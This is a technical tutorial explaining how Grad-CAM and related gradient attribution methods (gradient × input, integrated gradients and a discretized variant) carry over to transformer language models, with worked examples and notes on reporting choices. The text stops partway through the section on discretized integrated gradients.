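# Adapting Grad-CAM to Transformer Language Models: Embeddings, Attention Maps and Token-Level Attribution

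## How Grad-CAM works on images, and what a transformer computes instead

A token heatmap is a copy of a text in which the colour behind each token shows how much that token contributed to a language model's output. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model takes in and produces. If a model labels a film review negative, the heatmap might highlight "dull" and "overlong". If it labels a job application unsuitable, the heatmap might highlight a word that gives away the applicant's sex, which would reveal a fault in the model. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this task, called input attribution, as estimating what each input element contributes to a prediction. The estimate for a single token is its attribution score.

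One family of attribution methods bases its calculations on Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping), a technique for explaining image classifiers. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Grad-CAM* and listed natural language processing among the areas for future work. Grad-CAM is awkward to apply to transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, because they contain nothing that closely corresponds to the maps that Grad-CAM uses.

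### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM explains convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs and low elsewhere. Later layers apply filters to the maps from earlier layers, so the patterns progress from edges and textures to things like ears and wheels, while the grids become coarser. Each feature map in a layer is called a channel. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a classifier Selvaraju and colleagues used in many of their experiments, has 512 channels of 14 by 14 cells.

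The computation starts with an ordinary run of the network on the image. The user picks a class *c*, usually the predicted one, and takes its logit $y^c$, the raw score before the softmax function converts the scores of all classes into probabilities. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, then yields the gradient of this logit at every cell of every feature map in the last convolutional layer. A gradient of 0.5 at a cell means that a small increase in the cell's value would raise the logit by half that amount. Write $g_{ij}^k$ for the gradient at the cell in row *i* and column *j* of the map $A^k$. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all *Z* cells of the map and so obtains one weight per channel:

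$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}^k, \qquad g_{ij}^k = \partial y^c / \partial A_{ij}^k$$

It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and applies ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result is a grid as coarse as the feature maps. Bilinear interpolation enlarges it to the size of the image by filling the space between cells with smooth gradations. The soft contours in published heatmaps come from this smoothing and carry no information from the network.

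A small case makes the arithmetic concrete. Take a layer with two channels and a grid of 2 by 2 cells. Map one has the value 1 at the top left and zeros elsewhere, and map two has the value 2 at the bottom right and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the four gradients in map one are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which average to 0.5, and those in map two are −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4, which average to −0.25. Then

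$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(0.5\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}-0.25\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\right)=\mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

ReLU keeps only the top left. The pattern at the bottom right has an effect of the same size but counts against the class, so ReLU sets it to zero. Averaging the gradient also discards where in each map it was large, so all information about location comes from the feature maps.

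Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise because its channels respond to meaningful object parts and its cells still correspond to positions in the image. In a later version of the paper, they reported that the maps get progressively worse at earlier layers, and that averaging the gradients worked better than taking their maximum. They added ReLU to keep only evidence in favour of the class. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too. The target can be any differentiable output, not just a class score, and they also computed heatmaps for the words of image captions.

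Grad-CAM's weights are exact for networks that average each final feature map to a single number and compute the class score as a weighted sum of those averages. Class Activation Mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM, works only on these networks. The gradient at every cell of a map equals the map's class weight divided by *Z*, so Grad-CAM recovers CAM's weights up to a constant factor. The cells of the heatmap before ReLU add up to the class score, apart from any constant term. When more layers lie between the feature maps and the score, the weights are a linear approximation, valid for small changes around the given image.

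Grad-CAM proved useful for finding faults in models. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine, and the heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the training set, accuracy on test images rose from 82% to 90%.

### What the method takes for granted

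*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions behind the formula. The layer must have a spatial grid. Each channel must detect a meaningful pattern, so that a single weight for the whole channel makes sense. Each location in the grid must still correspond to a region of the image, or the enlarged heatmap would highlight the wrong place.

The assumption about channels holds only in part, even for images. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) compared the areas where single channels were active with the areas people had labelled as showing a concept, such as a colour or an object. For most concepts, single channels matched better than mixtures of channels, and rotating the channels into arbitrary mixtures made the representation markedly less interpretable. But the matches are loose. A critique in *Artificial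 Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even in the study's most interpretable network, only a small fraction of channels had an overlap above 4% with any concept, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area.

### From a sentence to a logit

The transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation, has no filters or grid. Given the phrase "not a dull film", and assuming for simplicity that each word is one token, it looks up a vector for each token in a learned table. This vector, called the token's embedding, has 512 coordinates in the original model and several thousand in large current ones. Each coordinate is analogous to a channel in the image case. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the original model also added to each embedding a vector that encodes the token's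 position.

Every layer begins with attention, which moves information between positions. The model multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value vector. To update the position of "dull", it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position, divides by the square root of the key's dimension $d_k$, and applies softmax, so that the results become positive weights that sum to one. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices, the whole operation is

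$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Suppose the attention weights for "dull" are 0.5 on "not", 0.1 on "a", 0.3 on "dull" itself and 0.1 on "film". The output at this position is then half the value vector of "not", plus a tenth of that of "a", and so on. The weights for all four positions form a 4-by-4 matrix, the attention map. This matrix is not a ready-made heatmap because, as Ferrando and colleagues note, the weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. A large weight on a very short value vector adds little to the output.

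Each layer performs several of these computations in parallel, using separate attention heads with their own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 80 layers of 64 heads for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, so a single input yields 5,120 attention maps.

The output of the heads does not replace the vector at a position. The model adds it to what was already there, and the path that carries the old vector past the attention block is a skip connection. A feed-forward network, which treats every position separately, then computes a second update, and the model adds that one too. Leaving out normalization steps, for a vector *x* at one position:

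$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \mathrm{Attn}, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{FFN}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The result is the hidden state at that position after the layer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) shows in its derivation that a hidden state is the initial vector plus all the updates that earlier blocks have added to it. This affects attribution in two opposite ways. Information about "dull" can move up through the layers at its own position without passing through any attention map, but the hidden state at "dull" also soon holds a good deal of information about "not".

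After the last layer, another matrix converts a hidden state into logits. Which hidden state it uses depends on the type of model. An encoder model processes the whole text at once, and every position can draw on every other. The best-known example is *BERT* (2018), which was trained to predict masked words from the context on both sides. For classification, BERT has a special token, [CLS], in front of the text, and a small classification head computes the class scores from that token's final hidden state. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this procedure in detail.

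A decoder-only model such as Llama writes one token at a time from the tokens before it. A mask sets the attention scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights become zero. In the first layer, "dull" could not draw on "film", and with otherwise identical scores its weights would become about 0.56, 0.11 and 0.33. The final hidden state at the last position yields one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and a heatmap explains one of these logits, such as the one for "Negative". An answer of several tokens needs a new set of attribution scores at every step. Huang and Chan (2026) take this approach in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as decoder-only models,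 although OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of its recent models.

Many recent models don't use standard attention in some of their layers. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 records of model releases up to September 2026 and found a growing use of hybrid designs, which can combine standard attention with linear attention. A linear attention layer combines all earlier tokens into a running state of fixed size. The model can't retrieve an individual token from that state, so a method that depends on standard attention maps can't be applied to these layers.

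### Deletion tests, faithfulness and plausibility

A deletion test removes or masks the tokens with the highest attribution scores and measures how far the model's output changes. If the scores for "not a dull film" are right, deleting "not" should change the output far more than deleting "a".

Selvaraju and colleagues ran a comparable check on 2,510 images. They masked patches of each image, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the changes with the heatmaps. The rank correlation for Grad-CAM was 0.254, which is weak but higher than the 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, an older gradient method.

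Such tests try to measure faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Their example is an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, even though the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want evaluations of faithfulness to exclude human judgement. They also warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to assess a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

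Benchmarks can measure the two properties separately. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer, has one set of measures for agreement with those passages and another for faithfulness. Faithfulness is still harder to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

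### Which assumptions fail for text

The Grad-CAM formula can be applied to text. A language model's logit has a gradient with respect to every embedding and hidden state, and in standard attention layers with respect to every attention weight, so one can compute a weighted sum after choosing where to compute it. The assumptions behind the formula are harder to carry over to text.

Losing the two-dimensional grid matters least, because the Grad-CAM formula works as well on a line of tokens as on a square of cells. But a coarse, smoothed heatmap is acceptable on an image only because neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same object. Hou and Castanon (2023) point out in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* that the important words in a review or a résumé may lie far apart. Interpolating between "not" and "dull" would highlight the "a" between them for no reason.

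The link between location and input fails more seriously in a transformer. In a convolutional network, each cell depends on a local patch that grows gradually with depth. Vaswani and colleagues note that one attention layer connects all pairs of positions in a sequence, while a single convolutional layer does not if its filter is shorter than the text. Hou and Castanon conclude that scores correspond directly to input tokens only at the embeddings, before the first transformer block. That may be slightly too strong, since the skip connections keep each token's own embedding as one term in the sum, though it is unclear how large that term still is after dozens of layers.

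Ferrando and colleagues explain why a single channel, or coordinate, often has no meaning of its own. If a network computes $xW_1W_2$, one can rotate the intermediate vector with any orthogonal matrix *O* and undo the rotation in the next step, since $xW_1OO^{-1}W_2$ gives the same output, so no coordinate is special. Applying a function such as ReLU to each coordinate separately rules out this free choice of rotation and makes it more likely that single coordinates stand for something. The feature maps that Grad-CAM uses have just passed through a ReLU. A transformer applies such functions inside its feed-forward blocks, but not to its embeddings or hidden states. Rotation does not change the heatmap values, because a sum of products over all channels is the same in any rotated coordinate system. But the weight of a channel no longer measures the importance of a recognizable pattern, and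 the case for averaging gradients over positions is much weaker, because the gradients at "not" and at "dull" may point in quite different directions and their average need not describe either word.

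## Which part of a transformer takes the place of the feature map

To apply Grad-CAM to a transformer, a researcher has to choose an array of numbers inside the model to treat as the feature map. Different choices give different heatmaps for the same input, so "Grad-CAM on a transformer" can refer to any of several procedures.

Wall and colleagues catalogued this family for Vision Transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into square patches and process each patch as a token. ViT-B/16, a common ViT, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patch tokens, plus a [CLS] token that the model uses for classification. ViTs otherwise work much like BERT, so most of the catalogue applies to text too.

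### Six candidates in every layer

ViT-B/16 and BERT-Base have the same dimensions: 12 layers, 768 coordinates per position, and 12 attention heads with 64 coordinates each. The input "[CLS] not a dull film" has five positions, ignoring the separator that BERT adds at the end. For this input, each layer contains the following six arrays, or tensors.

| Tensor | Each row is | Each column is | Size |
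|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized input to attention | a token | a channel | 5 × 768 |
| Attention map (one per head) | the token being updated | a token it draws on | 5 × 5 |
| Output of one attention head | the token being updated | a channel of that head | 5 × 64 |
| Normalized input to the feed-forward network | a token | a channel | 5 × 768 |
| Output of the feed-forward network | a token | a channel | 5 × 768 |
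| Hidden state after the layer | a token | a channel | 5 × 768 |

The normalized input to attention is a popular replacement for the feature map. Normalization rescales each token's vector using only that vector's own mean and variance, so it mixes no information between tokens. After the first layer, however, the vectors already contain context from other tokens. By layer 8, they have been through seven rounds of attention. Wall and colleagues' description of the tensor as free of context from other patches is therefore true only in the first layer.

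An attention map has no channels. Getting one score per token requires selecting a row, usually the one for [CLS], or averaging over rows, and the 12 heads can then serve as the channels. A head's output does have channels, but each of its rows is a weighted mix of tokens' value vectors. With the attention weights from the earlier example, half of the row for "dull" comes from the value vector of "not", but a heatmap would assign the whole score to "dull".

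The other three tensors belong to the feed-forward half of the layer. Two of them, the feed-forward output and the hidden state after the layer, have identical channel weights. The hidden state is a sum that includes the feed-forward output, and addition passes gradients through unchanged, so the logit has the same gradient with respect to both. The heatmaps still differ because Grad-CAM multiplies these weights by the feed-forward output alone in one case and by the full hidden state in the other.

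For decoder-only language models, Huang and Chan use the value vectors as the feature map, which are not among the six options in the catalogue. Value vectors have the advantage that each row still belongs to the token that supplies it.

### Layer, weights, heads and target

After choosing a tensor, one has to choose a layer. Hou and Castanon point out that a score computed at a given layer reflects only the part of the network after it. A score from an early layer therefore covers more of the computation, while one from a late layer leaves out early processing that may have little to do with the task.

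The channel weights come next. Write $F_{ik}$ for the value at position *i* and channel *k*, with [CLS] at position 1 and *N* positions in all. The weights can be the average gradient over the ordinary tokens or the gradient at [CLS] alone:

$$\alpha_k^{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{ik}}, \qquad \alpha_k^{\text{CLS}} = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{1k}}$$

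With either set of weights, the score of token *i* is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k F_{ik})$. The average is closer to the original Grad-CAM. The [CLS] version applies the gradient from one position to the vectors at all the others.

If the tensor comes in separate heads, the order of summing the heads and applying ReLU also matters. Suppose two heads contribute 0.6 and −0.4 to the score of "dull", and 0.3 and 0.1 to the score of "film". Summing the heads first and then applying ReLU gives 0.2 for "dull" and 0.4 for "film". Applying ReLU to each head first gives 0.6 for "dull" and still 0.4 for "film", so the top-ranked word changes from "film" to "dull".

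The number being explained is also a choice. Original Grad-CAM differentiates the logit, but some of the image-text methods that Wall and colleagues describe differentiate a softmax score instead. With two classes and a probability *p* for the first, the gradient of that probability is

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(\nabla y^1 - \nabla y^2)$$

A token that raises both logits equally gets no credit in a heatmap computed from the probability, but it does in one computed from the logit. For a film review, the probability heatmap shows what separates "negative" from "positive", while the logit heatmap may also highlight words that merely make the text look like a review.

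### Why the last layer can go blank

The hidden state after the last layer is a poor choice of feature map in a model that classifies from [CLS], though it might seem the natural counterpart of the last convolutional layer. The simplest classification head computes the logit as $y^c = w \cdot h_1$, where $h_1$ is the final hidden state at [CLS] and *w* is a learned vector. No other final hidden state appears in this formula, so the gradient at "not", "a", "dull" and "film" is zero. Averaging these gradients gives weights of zero, which make every score zero. Wall and colleagues saw this in ViT-B/16, where maps from the last layer were nearly blank when they averaged gradients over the patches.

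Using the gradient at [CLS] avoids the blank map but introduces a less visible problem. The weights are now *w*, and the score of "dull" at position *i* is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h_i)$, which is the logit the head would give if it read that position instead of [CLS]. But the head reads only [CLS], so replacing the final hidden state at "dull" with random numbers would change the heatmap without changing the output.

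In the last layer, the gradient at every token other than [CLS] is zero throughout the feed-forward half, because the feed-forward network processes each position separately. The gradient is also zero at those tokens' rows of the attention head outputs. Other tokens can influence [CLS] in this layer only through attention, which leaves two usable tensors. The normalized input to attention has a non-zero gradient at every token, because each token supplies a key and a value. The [CLS] row of the attention map also has non-zero gradients, and its columns still correspond to tokens.

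Both have become standard workarounds. *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, the documentation for the widely used pytorch-grad-cam library, lists the normalized input to attention in the last layer as a common target for ViTs. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) used the [CLS] row in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, for both a ViT and a BERT model that classified film reviews. They presented it as the best way they had found to apply Grad-CAM, but did not derive it from the original method.

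This version did badly in their deletion test on images. They masked pixels from the highest score to the lowest and averaged the ViT's accuracy over the range from 10% to 90% masked. A good heatmap makes accuracy fall quickly, so lower numbers are better. Grad-CAM scored 34.1, the plain attention map from the same layer scored 24.0 without using gradients, and Chefer and colleagues' new method scored 17.0. Wall and colleagues object that such a comparison tests one particular construction under the name of Grad-CAM. The result is evidence against using the last layer's [CLS] row this way, but a different tensor or layer might have done better or worse.

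Whether Grad-CAM gives a blank map at the last layer depends on how the model produces its output. Some classifiers average the final hidden states of all tokens and apply *w* to the average. Every position then has the same gradient, *w* divided by the number of tokens, and Grad-CAM at the last layer reproduces the exact decomposition that CAM gives for convolutional networks. In decoder-only models, the gradient is zero at the final hidden state of every token except the last, so the map is blank at all the earlier tokens.

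### How researchers report their choices

A reader can interpret a heatmap only if its authors say which of these options they used. Wall and colleagues screened about 550 papers from open-access computer vision and machine learning venues, which they had found through a search in April 2026. They identified 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a ViT or a model based on one. Of these, 101 papers (58%) cited only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods built for convolutional networks. Another 26 (15%) justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on earlier work that had adapted the method to ViTs. The remaining papers were spread over weaker forms of support:

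- 18 mentioned such earlier work without making clear that they had used its method.
- 17 cited only the pytorch-grad-cam code.
- 13 cited no source for Grad-CAM at all.

Wall and colleagues estimate that a single ViT-B/16 allows well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM heatmaps. Twelve layers, six tensors and two kinds of weights give 144, and changing the target or the order of ReLU and summation adds more. They drew many of these maps for one photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which the model classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, some the surroundings, and some looked almost like the inverse of the dog. Middle layers often gave more convincing maps than the last layer. We can't tell from one photograph how often the variants disagree, but a researcher could still choose, deliberately or not, the one that best fits their paper's argument.

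Even papers that give a formula sometimes leave the method unclear. One paper on classifying lung nodules averages the gradient over channels, which gives one weight per token instead of Grad-CAM's one weight per channel. It then sums the weighted vectors over all tokens. Read literally, this produces one number per channel rather than a map of the image, and the paper doesn't explain in detail how it gets its heatmap.

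In 135 of the 175 papers, the heatmaps served only as illustrations. In 23, a working system used them, for example to decide which patches to mask, so an unstated choice in those papers could change the system's results as well as the figures.

The audit covers vision models. About a third of its papers concern models that combine images with language, but its percentages cannot be applied to research on text-only models. The audit measures how well authors describe their methods. Wall and colleagues did not test whether the heatmaps are faithful.

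### What carries over to text

To draw a heatmap for a ViT, one must remove [CLS] and arrange the 196 patch scores in a 14 by 14 grid. Text doesn't need this rearrangement because token scores are already in reading order.

The user must still choose a tensor, a layer and weights, and the same name can refer to different tensors in different models. A ViT normalizes each vector before attention, whereas BERT normalizes after each addition, so in BERT the normalized input to one layer's attention is the same tensor as the previous layer's final hidden state. Choosing "the last normalization layer" therefore selects different tensors in the two models. In BERT it selects the final hidden states, where the gradient is zero at every token except [CLS].

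Models that process text and images together show how much the remaining choices can matter. BLIP can judge whether a caption matches an image. It does so with cross-attention, in which the caption's tokens supply the queries and the image patches supply the keys and values. Each row of a cross-attention map belongs to a word and each column to a patch. For word *j*, patch *i* and head *h*, with $A^h_{ji}$ as the attention weight, $N_p$ as the number of patches and *y* as the logit for "match", Wall and colleagues compute

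$$\alpha_{hj} = \frac{1}{N_p}\sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^h_{ji}}, \qquad L_{ji} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \alpha_{hj}A^h_{ji}\Big)$$

This gives a separate image heatmap for every word. For the caption "A dog on a white bed", the highlighted regions changed with the word and the layer. Middle layers tended to give compact regions. In later layers, the maps for ordinary words became diffuse or vanished as their gradients approached zero, which is the [CLS] problem again. One remedy is to take the head weights from the caption's [CLS] row and apply them to the chosen word's row.

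After cross-attention, all tensors have one row per caption token and none per patch. They therefore can't provide a heatmap of the image, but they could provide scores for the words of the caption.

Researchers have chosen different layers for image-text models. ALBEF, an earlier model, came with heatmaps from the third layer of the part that combines image and text, and eight of the papers in the audit adopted its method. *Visual Analytics for Efficient Image Exploration and User-Guided Image Captioning* (2023) compared the 12 cross-attention layers, each with 12 heads, in BLIP's matching component. It measured how well Grad-CAM agreed with the labels in RefCOCO+, a dataset that records which object in an image each word refers to. Agreement was best at layer 7, by a wide margin over other layers and over plain cross-attention. Such a measurement is a better basis for choosing a layer than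 visual impression, although it measures plausibility and not faithfulness.

In *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024) compared Grad-CAM with their own method for finding irrelevant objects that disturb a robot arm, so that they could edit them out of the camera image. For Grad-CAM, they took cross-attention values and gradients from layer 6 of the control model Octo-Base, halfway through the network, and averaged over heads and instruction tokens. In the example they show, the heatmaps missed most of the irrelevant objects that affected the robot's movements, and the robot failed its task. Hancock and colleagues warn that the outcome can depend on the layer. They state which one they used, so others can check whether a different layer would have found the objects.

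A reproducible description of a text heatmap must name the exact model, the tensor and the layer or layers. It must also give the target, including whether that is a logit or a probability and, for a generated answer, which token it belongs to. It must explain how gradients become weights, how heads and layers are combined, and where ReLU is applied. It should also say how the display treats special tokens such as [CLS], how it turns word-piece scores into word scores, and how it maps scores to colours. A common scaling sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, so even a nearly blank map can show a brightly coloured word.

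For the film review, such a description could read: "We explain the logit for 'negative'. The feature map is the input to attention in layer 12 of our fine-tuned BERT model. We average the gradients over all tokens except [CLS] and [SEP], multiply each token's vector by the averaged gradient, sum over the 768 channels and apply ReLU. We add up the scores of each word's pieces and divide by the highest score in the text."

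## Reducing the gradient at an embedding to one score per token

At the input embeddings, each vector still belongs to exactly one token. The gradient at each embedding has one number per channel, often thousands in all, but a heatmap shows one number per token, so researchers combine the gradient's numbers into a single score. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists three common ways to do this, and the choice can reverse the ranking of the tokens.

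### Norm, product and averaged weights

Write $e_i$ for the embedding of token *i* and $g_i$ for the gradient of the logit with respect to that embedding. One common score is the length of the gradient, its L2 norm:

$$s_i = \lVert g_i\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k g_{ik}^2}$$

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Jacobian Scopes* that the gradient's norm is the most the logit can change per unit of change in the embedding, for small changes. With a norm of 1.01, moving the embedding by 0.1 in the most effective direction changes the logit by about 0.1. A norm is never negative, so it can't separate tokens that support the output from tokens that count against it.

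Gradient × input keeps the sign. It multiplies the gradient by the embedding and sums over channels:

$$s_i = g_i\cdot e_i = \sum_k g_{ik}\,e_{ik}$$

The result is a linear estimate of how far the logit would fall if a vector of zeros replaced the embedding. Some methods then apply ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero. For the label "negative" and the text "not a dull film", "not" may well have a negative score, so after ReLU it would look as irrelevant as "a".

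Grad-CAM in its original form also multiplies, sums and applies ReLU, but it uses the same averaged gradient for every token.

Suppose a text has two tokens and each embedding has four channels. Token A has the embedding (2, −1, 0.5, 0) and the gradient (0.1, 0.2, −0.4, 0.9). Token B has the embedding (1, 1, 0, 0) and the gradient (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0). The gradient averaged over the two tokens is (0.15, 0.15, −0.2, 0.45), and the scores are as follows.

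| Score | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1.01 | 0.22 |
| Gradient × input | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Gradient × input with ReLU | 0 | 0.3 |
| Grad-CAM, with averaged gradients | 0.05 | 0.30 |

A scores far higher than B on the norm, but B scores higher on the other three measures. Most of A's norm comes from the fourth channel, where the gradient is 0.9, so the logit would react strongly to a change there. But A's embedding is zero in that channel, so the channel adds nothing to gradient × input, and the other three channels add up to 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.2. B's gradients are small, but they have the same sign as its embedding.

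Averaging moves A's score from −0.2 to 0.05 because B's gradient now makes up half of the weights. A third token in the text would change A's score again, even if A's own gradient stayed the same. Grad-CAM at this layer also gives repeated words the same score in models such as Llama, because these models don't add position information to the embeddings and the averaged weights are the same for every token. In "a good cast but not a good film", both uses of "good" would get the same colour. Gradient × input can give them different scores, since each occurrence has its own gradient.

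Many text methods called Grad-CAM skip the averaging. The formula that Hou and Castanon call Grad-CAM, for example, multiplies each channel of a hidden state by the gradient at that same position, sums over channels and applies ReLU. This is gradient × input at a chosen layer, followed by ReLU. It avoids the odd effects of averaging, but its results are not evidence about the original Grad-CAM weighting.

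Papers also use "gradient × input" for different calculations. *ABLE* (2026), which uses attribution scores to compare language models, sums over channels as above, partly because this needs only one forward and one backward pass per example. *GlobEnc* (2022) multiplies channel by channel, then takes the L2 norm of the products. In the worked example, this gives 0.35 for A and 0.22 for B, which ranks A above B again and loses the sign. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) lists two more ways to reduce the plain gradient, the mean over channels and the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values).

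Rotating the coordinate system of the embeddings changes the mean, the L1 norm and the norm of the channel products, but not the sum of products or the L2 norm of the gradient. If the coordinates are largely arbitrary, the first three scores are partly arbitrary too.

### How much the choice matters in practice

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, show a film review in which the word "eastwood" scored highest of all tokens by gradient norm and lowest by gradient × input. To find out which score to trust, they planted artificial tokens in training texts that alone determined the label. They confirmed that the trained models relied on the planted tokens, then checked how often each method ranked these tokens highest.

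For BERT, the gradient norm found between 87% and 100% of the planted tokens, depending on the dataset and the type of shortcut. Gradient × input found 29% to 59%, and the mean over channels found 34% to 46%. But for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, gradient × input found every planted token when a single token gave away the label, while the norm found only 29% to 37% on one of the three datasets. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy, but did not test this.

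Gradient × input is also uninformative in BERT when the input is the sum of the word, position and segment embeddings, because the model immediately normalizes that sum. Normalization cancels any change in the vector's length, so shrinking it has almost no effect on the logit until it is nearly zero. The dot product of the gradient and this vector is therefore zero apart from rounding and the effect of a small constant in the normalization. A useful score requires either the word embedding alone or the normalized vector, and a paper should state which one it used.

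On newer decoder-only models, the gap between the gradient norm and gradient × input looks much smaller. Liu and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the top-scored 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct next token, where a more negative change is better. On passages that require long-range context, the gradient norm scored −1.30 for Llama-3.2 1B and their version of gradient × input scored −1.28, against −0.26 for random tokens. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gradient norm scored −1.68 and gradient × input did slightly better at −1.72. These passages had no planted answer, so the test could not show whether either method found the tokens that mattered most.

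### Why a local gradient can mislead

All of these scores use the gradient at a single point, the original text. That gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but deleting or replacing a word is a large change.

One problem is saturation. Suppose a channel raises the logit one for one until the channel reaches 1 and has no effect beyond that. At a value of 2, its gradient is zero, so it contributes nothing to any of the scores above, even though setting it to zero would lower the logit by 1.

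Curvature causes errors even where the gradient is large. If the logit is $x^2$ and $x$ is 3, the gradient is 6 and gradient × input gives 18. Setting $x$ to zero would lower the logit by only 9, because the gradient shrinks as $x$ approaches zero.

A third difficulty is cancellation. If one channel of a word's embedding contributes 5 and another −5, gradient × input gives zero. Zero may be a good estimate of the effect of setting the whole embedding to zero, but a reader could take it to mean that the model does not use the word. The gradient norm avoids this cancellation, but it measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

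### Integrated gradients for text

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, replaces the gradient at one point with an average over a path. The user first picks a baseline *b*, a set of vectors that should stand for missing information, such as zeros or the embedding of the padding token. The method then moves all embeddings together in *m* equal steps from the baseline to the real text, computes the gradient at each step, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

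$$s_i = (e_i-b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{n=1}^{m}\nabla_{e_i}\,y\Big(b+\frac{n}{m}(e-b)\Big)$$

For the saturated channel above, with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is correct. In general, the scores of all tokens add up to the difference between the logit for the text and the logit for the baseline, apart from the error caused by using a finite number of steps. This property, called completeness, lets users check whether they have taken enough steps.

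Integrated gradients requires one gradient computation per step. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, undated course notes on attribution, estimates that this usually takes about 50 to 300 passes through the model. The extra computation doesn't always help. When Bastings and colleagues used zeros as the baseline for BERT, integrated gradients found exactly the same share of planted tokens as gradient × input on every dataset, with either 100 or 1,000 steps.

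Changing the baseline mattered far more. On long film reviews with a single planted token, integrated gradients found the token 59% of the time with zeros as the baseline, 28% with the padding token, and 99% with [MASK], the token that BERT learned to fill in during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also uses [MASK] as the baseline, for a diffusion language model. That model learns to predict masked tokens at every position, so its [MASK] embedding represents missing information. Models that write one token at a time have no baseline trained to represent missing information, since neither zeros nor padding tokens had that role in their training.

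### Paths that stay closer to words

The path is also a problem. In the sentence "the movie was good!", an example from *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021), the vector halfway between the embeddings of "good" and the padding token belongs to no word. The model was not trained on such vectors, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it processes real text.

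Sanyal and Ren measure this problem as the average distance between the points on the path and the nearest word embedding. Their alternative, discretized integrated gradients, builds a bent path from the word towards the baseline:

1. Look up the nearest neighbours of the current word in the embedding table and choose one as an anchor.
2. Adjust the anchor so that each of its channels lies between the current word's value and the baseline's value.
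3. Use the adjusted vector as the next point on the path, and repeat the search from the anchor.

If a channel is 0.8 for "good" and 0.2 for the baseline, the algorithm can keep an anchor value of 0.5. It replaces a value of 0.9, which is outside the range, with one a small step from 0.8 towards 0.2. The points therefore lie near words but usually not exactly on them.

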